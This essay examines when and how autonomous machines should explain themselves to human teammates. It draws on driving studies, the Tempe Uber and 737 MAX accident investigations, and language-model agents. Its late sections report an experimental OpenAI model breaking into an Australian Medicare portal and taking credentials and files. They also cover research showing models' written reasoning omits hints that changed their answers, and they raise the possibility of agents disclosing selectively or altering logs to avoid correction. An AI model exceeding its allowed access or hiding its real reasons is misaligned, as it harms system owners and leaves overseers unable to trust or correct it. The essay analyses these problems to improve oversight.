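Christopher Miller, who studies how people delegate work to machines (and is not the Tim Miller who reviewed research on explanation), has raised a problem with explaining things in the moment. People often hand work to a machine because they have too much to do, and reading about what it is doing and why takes up some of the attention it was supposed to save them. Sometimes the machine can't send them anything at all, as when an enemy is jamming the radio.

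His remedy is to provide the same information at another time. Suppose a supervisor sends an agent on a reconnaissance mission. They agree beforehand that the agent will spend an hour travelling to the search area and an hour searching it. If it has found a target by then, it will watch the target for another hour, and otherwise it will leave. Forty-five minutes in, the supervisor knows without any message that the agent is still on its way, why it is going there, and that it will start searching in 15 minutes. These three facts correspond to the three levels of Chen's transparency model. If she later hears only that the agent is watching something, she can infer that it has found a target.

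Training works in a similar way, but further in advance. After the mission, a debriefing can explain decisions that nobody had time to discuss. It comes too late to correct them, but the supervisor will understand the agent better next time. Miller cites a meta-analysis by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, covering 46 samples and 2,136 people, in which debriefings improved effectiveness by about 25% on average. Those debriefings were presumably between people, so the result doesn't show that a machine's explanations would help as much.

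Designers can start even earlier, by developing explanation models while engineers are still designing the vehicle. Grundt, Saxena and colleagues (2025) describe this field, explainability engineering, in *Context-aware, Ante-hoc Explanations of Driving Behaviour*. The car might then not have to work out an explanation in traffic, but somebody would have to check that the prepared explanation matches what the car's software actually did.

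A supervisor who relies on a plan can be misled when the plan fails. If the agent crashes after ten minutes, the supervisor will be wrong about where it is, what it is doing and what it will do next. Miller accepts this and still expects the agent to report its status, or at least any departures from the plan. A change of plan is also one of the seven triggers, so the two proposals are more compatible than they first seem. When a team prepares well, the robot has fewer surprises to announce and can keep its messages shorter.

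### A rule for when to speak

The two proposals can be combined in a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a manoeuvre will surprise the handler, C the attention that a surprise costs her, and L the attention it takes to listen to a message. The robot should speak when

> p × C > L

Suppose the search robot makes 40 manoeuvres an hour, and a message takes 3 seconds of the handler's attention. Without messages, an average of two manoeuvres an hour would surprise her, and she would spend 30 seconds each time working out what had happened. Five of the 40 are unusual, and each of these has a 30% chance of surprising her. They account for 1.5 of the two expected surprises, so each of the other 35 has only about a 1.4% chance.

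| What the robot announces | Seconds spent listening | Seconds lost to surprises | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Every manoeuvre | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| The five unusual manoeuvres | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Announcing every manoeuvre takes 120 seconds and saves 60, so the handler would be better off with a silent robot. Announcing only the five unusual manoeuvres takes 15 seconds and saves 45. The robot should announce any manoeuvre that has more than a 3/30, or 10%, chance of surprising her.

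The biggest assumption is that a message always removes the surprise. The message about the fallen cabinet, for example, would not have corrected the handler's mistake. If messages work only half the time, the threshold doubles to 20%, and announcing the five manoeuvres saves 22.5 seconds but still takes 15. If they work a third of the time, the robot might as well say nothing, because the announcements save only as much time as they take.

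The robot also has to identify which manoeuvres are likely to surprise her. If it explained five at random, an average of 0.25 of them would be surprising, so the explanations would take 15 seconds of her attention and save 7.5 on average.

The example also treats every second as equally valuable. If the handler is helping to lift a beam, 3 seconds of listening might disrupt her as much as 15 seconds would at other times. The threshold would then be 50%, and even the five unusual manoeuvres wouldn't justify a message unless the surprise would also disrupt her more at that moment. In *Efficiently Explained*, Bairy and Fränzle propose using SEEV, a model of how people distribute their attention, to decide when and how often a system should explain itself.

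The calculation also leaves out how messages affect each other. A handler who has heard thirty pointless announcements may not listen to the next one. C should also include the harm from acting on a wrong belief before the surprise comes. At the glass-walled office, that harm would be many minutes of delay for an injured man, so even a small chance that the handler had misunderstood would justify the sentence about glass.

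The same calculation can include preparation. Suppose a five-minute briefing before the search would halve the number of surprises, saving 30 seconds an hour. If all seconds counted equally, the briefing would save as much time as it took after ten hours of searching. If a second during the search is worth five beforehand, it would take two hours. Miller's approach therefore suits a robot that the same team uses every week better than one that a visiting handler will use once.

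The result changes a lot when a surprise can injure someone. Suppose that one surprise in a hundred leads to an injury, for example because the robot reverses towards a firefighter, and that the team would give up ten hours of attention to prevent one injury. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so the risk adds 360 seconds to the average time lost to a surprise, bringing it to 390. The threshold falls to about 0.8%, and announcing all 40 manoeuvres takes 120 seconds and saves 780.

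That holds only if the messages prevent the injuries and the handler is still listening by the fortieth. A message can also increase her risk of injury by distracting her at a dangerous moment. Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues hypothesize that explanations can reduce the risk in traffic conflicts if they reach the right person at the right time. In many cases, it would be better for the robot to wait until people are out of its way.

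The rule takes into account only attention and harm. The philosophical argument is that the handler is owed a reason. If so, the robot can't withhold it just because the rule favors silence, though the reason could often wait until the debriefing.

### What the car is doing, or why

There is little evidence for estimating these quantities. According to *Optimal Explanation Generation using Attention Distribution Model*, most research on explanations in automated vehicles concerns their content, and much less concerns their frequency and timing. Most of the existing experiments involve cars.

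In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students did all the driving except when the car braked by itself to avoid a collision, for instance when a pedestrian stepped into the road. Just before the car braked, one group heard what it was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both and a fourth heard nothing.

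Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. Among students who didn't hear what the car was doing, hearing the reason made no difference. Road-edge crossings were the only one of six driving measures that the messages affected significantly (p<0.01). If the messages had no real effect, there would still be about a 6% chance of at least one result this strong among six independent measures.

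A driver can feel the car braking, so the notice "Car is braking", without a reason, told her almost nothing. A handler who isn't looking at her screen can't feel the robot turn, so despite this result, a short notice may still usually be enough for her. Koo and colleagues suspect that the notice also made drivers think the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. If so, a robot that constantly reports what it is doing might have the same effect on its handler.

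The researchers also report that the combined message made drivers feel worst, and conclude that designers may have to trade comfort for safety. But the paper says that higher scores meant more positive feelings, and if that is correct, its averages point the other way, so I wouldn't rely on this result. The finding that drivers accepted the car more when they heard reasons doesn't have this problem.

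### Before or after the action

*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested timing more directly. Thirty-two people rode in a simulated car that did all the driving. Each person took four rides of six to eight minutes, and on each ride the car did three unexpected but reasonable things. On one ride it gave no explanations. On the other three, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand ("Rerouting, traffic reported ahead"), explained it within a second afterwards, or explained it beforehand and then asked for permission.

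People trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand (p=0.013 against no explanation and p=0.018 against explaining afterwards). When the researchers pooled the rides with explanations beforehand and those with explanations afterwards, trust was not significantly higher than on rides without explanations (p=0.48). So most of the benefit seemed to depend on timing. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly.

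The car that asked for permission gave people more control, but they rated it as less intelligent than the one that explained itself and went ahead (p=0.041). Its average trust rating was also lower, although people placed the two about equally when they ranked the four rides by trust. Perhaps they wanted to be able to refuse but found it tiring to keep deciding, or thought a competent car wouldn't need to ask.

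The comparison is flawed because each version of the car faced different events. For example, the car that explained beforehand slowed down for an oversized vehicle, while the one that explained afterwards changed lanes to avoid a truck that had stopped abruptly. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from the events. The car was also never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether early explanations help people notice mistakes.

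LeMasurier (2024) found a similar pattern with robots that run into problems during a task. People trusted a robot more and saw it as more intelligent if it predicted a problem and explained it in advance than if it explained the failure afterwards. They also found the advance explanations more timely and easier to understand. Advance warning is useful for a team because a firefighter who hears that the robot can't open the next door may reach it before the robot does.

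Late explanations can still be worthwhile. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which a car asked the driver to take over and explained why only afterwards. The explanation didn't significantly increase trust, but drivers felt they understood the system and its requests better. Miller hopes debriefings will have a similar benefit.

### How much to say

The cost of listening also depends on how much the message contains. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat this as a problem of compression. Suppose the search robot gives each room a score for how urgently it should search it, based on heat, noise, distance and so on. It could explain the scores to the handler by sorting the rooms into groups. Let X be a room's features, Y its score and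 Z the group it belongs to. The best grouping is the one that maximises

> I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

The first term measures how informative the explanation is, as the number of bits the group provides about the score. I(X; Z) measures how complex the explanation is, as the number of bits the group retains about the room's features. β sets how heavily complexity is penalized. The robot might use ten groups, such as "warm, quiet rooms near the stairs", if β is low, but only two, "warm rooms first, then the rest", if β is high.

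The researchers tested whether these quantities were related to people's workload and understanding. In two simple tasks, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples, people reported a higher workload when the explanation was more complex. They also understood less about which features mattered when the groups predicted the score less well. A second measure of understanding, based on how the agent should behave, showed this relationship only in the grid task. The researchers think the colour task's more complicated display may explain the difference.

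The formula seems to capture a trade-off between understanding and workload, but somebody still has to choose β. A handler in the middle of a search needs a higher value than an engineer reading the logs the next day. Sanneman and colleagues also note that transparency increased workload in some earlier studies, made little difference in others, and reduced it in others because people got information they needed. One would expect these mixed results if a message can save more effort than it takes to process.

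Detailed explanations can also unsettle people. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) had 39 people ride as passengers in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Some explanations were vague, while others named what the car had detected ("Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane"). The specific explanations exposed the car's mistakes, such as taking a van for a bus, and the researchers varied the number of mistakes.

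Passengers became more anxious and felt less safe when specific explanations revealed more errors. It is less clear whether they felt safer with specific explanations than with vague ones. According to the paper's abstract, they did when the car made few errors, but according to its introduction, the level of detail had no significant effect on perceived safety.

Hiding a car's mistakes from passengers is tolerable if the mistakes are harmless and the passengers can't do anything about them. Mistaking a van for a bus, for example, is harmless if the car should stop for either. But if a car often misidentifies what is in front of it, some anxiety may be justified. The handler, unlike a passenger, can act on what she learns. A message that reveals what the heat camera can't see may make her more anxious about the search, but she can then send someone to look.

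People don't always need to know why a system acted. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested visual explanations in real vehicles on the road, using mixed reality to add them to the passenger's view. Showing what the car had detected improved trust, perceived safety and situation awareness without adding to mental load, even when the display didn't explain why the car acted. They also compared constant explanations with ones that appeared only in risky situations, and concluded that estimated traffic risk could control the timing, particularly when passengers have too much information. A car can estimate risk more easily than its passenger's surprise, but risky situations aren't always the surprising ones, since a harmless detour may be unexpected and a dangerous junction may be familiar.

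### What people say they want

In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 18 people to watch 38 short driving clips as if they were passengers and rate from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation was. The clips' average ratings ranged from 2.27 to 8.22. With 18 people and a typical standard deviation of 2.97, the standard error of each average is about 0.7, so the differences between situations are clearly real. This supports explaining some manoeuvres and not others.

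But people disagreed a lot about the same clip, with a standard deviation of almost three points. They agreed most about near-crashes and less about ordinary driving. People the researchers classed as aggressive drivers, for instance because they usually drove well above the speed limit, gave ratings 18% lower than cautious drivers. A single threshold would therefore annoy some people and leave others wondering what the car was doing.

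Shen and colleagues also published a larger set of 1,103 clips, each annotated with an explanation, the moment to give it and a score for how necessary it is. They used the set to train a model that predicts from the camera images whether an explanation is needed. The 18 participants didn't rate the full set, so we can't use these scores to measure how widely people disagree about those clips.

People agree most that they want an explanation in near-crashes, when a car has the least time to give one beforehand. The car in Du's study explained itself seven seconds before it acted, but a car that brakes for a child in the road may have less than a second. It should brake first and explain once it has stopped.

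People who watch clips for a study also have little else to do, whereas real passengers read, work or sleep. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) recorded when passengers on real roads wanted explanations while they were free to do other things. The car seemed to drive itself, but a hidden human driver controlled it. Data on the car's motion and the passenger's physical state were the most useful for predicting when passengers wanted an explanation. A sudden swerve probably makes people look up and wonder why, even if they weren't watching the road.

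A handler can't feel the robot swerve, so some of these signals won't carry over to a collapsed building. She also wants explanations for different reasons. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, write that transparency in a fully self-driving car may serve trust and comfort more than safety, while the driver of a semi-autonomous car needs it when the car hands over control. The handler is more like that driver, because she may have to take over or send help.

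A fire service could collect its own data during training. Each handler could press a button whenever she wanted an explanation, and mark the messages she didn't need. The robot would then be better at estimating which manoeuvres surprise her. The instructor would have to record cases like the glass-walled office, where the handler wouldn't think to press the button.

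## Deployed systems: accident reports and language-model agents

A fire service that records when its handlers want explanations can also count the manoeuvres for which nobody wanted one, but accident investigators rarely have such a count. They start from a crash and work backwards, so they can often establish what information was missing, who lacked it, and whether it could have arrived in time. They don't study the trips on which the same information was missing but no harm resulted, or on which a message would only have distracted somebody. Their reports can therefore show how missing information contributed to a death, but not how often explanations would prevent one.

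### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and take over in an emergency, so she and the car were a human-autonomy team. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

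| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the car told the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Nothing |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around an unknown object | Nothing |
| 1.2 | Registered an emergency and held back from braking for one second | Nothing |
| 0.2 | Started a gradual slowdown | Sounded an alert |

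The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no danger, and it relied on the operator to step in if the danger was real.

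The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency.

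She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations and pedestrians who cross in the middle of a block, and she had travelled this route 73 times with the car in control. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor.

The alert came far too late. About 19 minutes earlier, the operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the self-driving system was disengaging. If she had needed three seconds again, even an alert at the start of the one-second delay wouldn't have helped. Volvo's collision warning might have helped, but Uber had disabled it during self-driving, partly to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Volvo's automatic braking, which Uber had also disabled, would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, even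 if the operator had done nothing.

It is less clear that an explanation would have helped. If the car had announced five seconds before impact that it couldn't identify an object on the left, the operator might have looked up in time. But the message would have worked as an alert, and its content would hardly have mattered. The software presumably had trouble classifying many harmless objects too, so she might have heard such messages all evening and stopped listening. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and nobody knows on how many of those trips such a message would have been useful.

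The NTSB made six recommendations, none of which was to give operators explanations. Uber mostly changed the car and its supervision. It kept Volvo's safety systems on, removed the delay, put a second operator back in the car, and installed a camera that triggers an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

After the crash, however, the car's records showed why the software had failed to predict the woman's path. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its classification changes. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This supports the weakest of the three demands, that a system should be able to explain. It also fits what Atakishiyev and colleagues write about accidents, that consumers and regulators examine a car's driving system afterward to find out whether its decisions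 caused the crash.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when it was pointing too high. Boeing had designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

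According to a summary of the Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the pilots lost control because MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. The sensor measured the angle at which the wing met the air. The summary calls MCAS "undisclosed", and pilots' manuals didn't describe it.

The aircraft had behaved similarly on its previous flight. That crew landed safely, but they reported the defect incompletely, and the engineers didn't fix it. So the pilots of flight 610 got no explanation from either the machine or their colleagues.

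NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reports that the factors investigators listed as contributing to the crash included alerts and distractions in the cockpit, missing documentation about how the systems would behave, and deficiencies in the crew's communication and manual control. The investigators also criticised Boeing, writing in a passage quoted by Malaysiakini that the design and certification of MCAS "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control".

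The operator in Tempe had the training but received no timely alert. The Lion Air pilots had not been trained on the function that was pushing the nose down, though they received many alerts. Neither team received an explanation at the time, but one would probably have been much more useful to the pilots than to the operator.

Suppose the cockpit had displayed "Lowering the nose because the left sensor shows it too high." This explanation would have been faithful, since that reading triggered MCAS, and it would have exposed the mistake, because the pilots could have compared the reading with their other instruments. The pilots were paying attention, they had minutes instead of seconds, and they had information that MCAS lacked. These are good conditions for giving reasons, although one more message might have gone unnoticed among so many alerts.

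Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. By then Boeing and the US aviation regulator had told airlines how to deal with unwanted nose-down movements, including which switches would stop them. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used those switches and then found that they couldn't adjust the trim by hand. American and Ethiopian investigators later disagreed about how much the crew's handling had contributed to the crash.

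The second crash is evidence against relying on information alone. The psychological argument depends on the assumption that people who can predict a machine will have fewer accidents with it, but a pilot may understand what the machine is doing and still be unable to undo it. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, and the US regulator required pilots to train on the revised system. The sociotechnical argument tends to give too little weight to remedies like these, which improve the machine and prepare people better to use it.

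### Surprised pilots and inattentive operators

Since the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods had been studying how airline pilots lose track of their automation. Pilots told them about aircraft that changed operating modes without a new instruction, or that followed a setting somebody had entered much earlier. Sarter and Woods traced such "automation surprises" to a combination of automation that could act by itself, pilots who did not fully understand it, and displays that showed little of what it was doing. Pilots were often unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, because ordinary flights never exposed them.

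All of these causes were present on the Lion Air flight. The case also shows why explaining only on request isn't always enough, since pilots can't ask about a function they don't know exists. According to the philosophical argument, the pilots were entitled to be told about MCAS without asking, but Boeing could have mostly met that obligation by describing it in the manual.

The operator in Tempe, by contrast, had stopped watching. The NTSB cites research from several industries showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and are worse at noticing its failures when they are rare. A more reliable car would therefore have made her job harder. Regular explanations of ordinary manoeuvres might have made things worse by reassuring her that the car was in charge. Koo and colleagues suspected that their messages about braking reassured drivers in this way.

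### Agents that write out their reasoning

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in several steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Without being asked, many of these agents write a plan before they start, comment on their progress, and produce pages of reasoning before they answer. They seem to do what Kong and colleagues ask of AI systems.

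But the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Mirsky and colleagues warn that it can omit factors that influenced the answer, and that a fluent rationale can make people readier to accept a recommendation even when it doesn't identify the recommendation's real basis. A language model can leave out the real reason even without searching for the shortest explanation, which is how a planning algorithm can produce a false one if no rule requires the explanation to be true.

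Researchers can test for this by adding a reason to the prompt and checking whether the model's stated reasoning includes it. Suppose a language model has to decide from a list of sensor readings which of four rooms the robot should search first, and it chooses room B. The researchers then repeat the question with one extra line saying that the fire chief suspects room C, and the model chooses C. If its reasoning covers heat and noise but not the chief's suspicion, it has left out something that changed its answer.

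They repeat this with many questions and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint. If the model switches to the suggested room after the hint in 60 of 200 cases, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those, the simple score is 15/60, or 25%. However, models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. If 20 answers switch to either of the two rooms that nobody suggested, chance accounts for about ten switches per room. About 50 of the 60 switches are then due to the hint, and if the model mentions the hint only in those cases, the corrected score is 15/50, or 30%.

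Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published results from tests like this in 2025. They used six kinds of hint and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just a matter of brevity. Developers have since replaced both models, so the figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today.

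The test is also limited to the reasons that researchers thought of planting, and a model could pass by mentioning the hint without admitting that it relied on it. Most of the hints were easy to use. A model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out, so it has no need to write about it. Later in 2025, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried hints that took several steps to use, and the models nearly always wrote out those steps. If this holds more generally, an agent's written reasoning is a better guide to how it solved a hard problem than to why it chose one of several easy options.

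People would fail the test as well. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. So a handler can't assume that a colleague's stated reasons are complete either, though she has a lifetime's experience of where people's explanations go wrong and much less of where a language model's do.

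Omissions can also mislead. Mirsky and colleagues point out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even if every disclosed fact is true. An agent trying to avoid correction would have a particular reason to disclose selectively.

### The agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an experimental OpenAI model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model had difficulty obtaining the information, examined technical information and source code, and went beyond what was publicly available.

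The site belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model ran commands there, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI discovered this only in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It informed the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

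It is unclear from these facts whether the model wrote anything about the intrusion at the time, in its reasoning or its answer, but its developer did not know for about two months. Even if the model had written "The public figures are incomplete, so I am opening the internal files", that would have warned nobody unless a person or a monitoring program was reading. A handler with one robot can read its messages as they arrive, but no one can do that for all of a company's training runs, so a disclosure there has to trigger something, such as a pause or an alert to a person who can stop the agent.

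Services Australia, the agency that ran the site, wasn't part of the team either. Theories of joint action explain why partners should warn each other, but the agency had never agreed to work with the model. It had a claim to be told because of what the model did to its systems, and OpenAI was responsible for telling it. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring. As in Tempe, the remedies concern what the machine can do and who is watching it, more than what it reports about itself.

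### What a false explanation does to the three arguments

All three arguments for explanation assume that the explanation is true, but a false one damages them differently.

False explanations matter to the psychological argument because they give the handler a new wrong reason instead of correcting an existing one. A false explanation may also be harder to correct than the handler's own guess, because it seems to come from the best possible source.

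The sociotechnical argument can hold even when some of the reasons an agent gives are false. Suppose an agent tells the robot's handler that it will send the robot to the north stairwell because that route is the safest, when it actually chose the stairwell because an old instruction mentioned it first. If the robot does go there, the handler can still coordinate the medics around it. But the false reason matters once conditions change. If smoke fills the north side, she will expect the agent to choose another route, and it may not. For coordination, then, accurate notices of actions and plans are more urgent than accurate reasons.

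The philosophical argument fails immediately, even if nobody is harmed. Herbert, the manager whose program rejected April because she is a Black woman, would be no more able to answer for his decision if the program told him it had rejected her for lack of experience. He might be less able to, because he would have less reason to be suspicious.

### Checking explanations against records

Defenders of explanation may reply that people can check a machine's explanation against other evidence. The Tempe investigation is an example, although the explanation there came from a person. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash. The tablet's records showed no interaction, and a video service's records showed that her account had been streaming throughout the trip. The investigators could therefore work out what had happened without relying on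 what she told them.

They could do the same with an agent. If it reports that it took its figures from a public web page, the network log will show which pages it requested. If a robot says it will search the north stairwell next, anyone can watch where it goes. Claims about reasons are harder to check, because the same action can have different causes. Engineers can sometimes rerun the decision with the stated reason removed. If a robot still turns after they delete a heat reading, for example, the heat wasn't necessary for the turn.

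The reply works as long as the records are independent of the explanation. A log that the agent writes itself may contain the same omissions as its reasoning, and an agent that can alter the log could remove the evidence. The records also have to include what influenced the system's behavior. In Tempe they included the changing classifications, which directly affected the predicted path. A language model's internal calculations aren't labeled in this way, so a complete log of its actions may still not show why it took them.

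Even a false reason can be useful to someone who checks it. If an agent says it opened a file to find spending figures, but the file contains passwords, an engineer who notices the mismatch knows where to look. Without a stated reason, she would have to guess what the agent was supposed to be doing there.

Most of this checking happens after an accident. It can help to repair the system or hold somebody to account, but it can't prevent the first accident. Mirsky and colleagues want people to be able to check explanations during the work, through interfaces that preserve links to the evidence and let people correct an explanation's premises. At the glass-walled office, the robot could have attached its heat image to the report that it had found nobody. The handler could then have compared the image with the colour video and seen that the man appeared only in the video.
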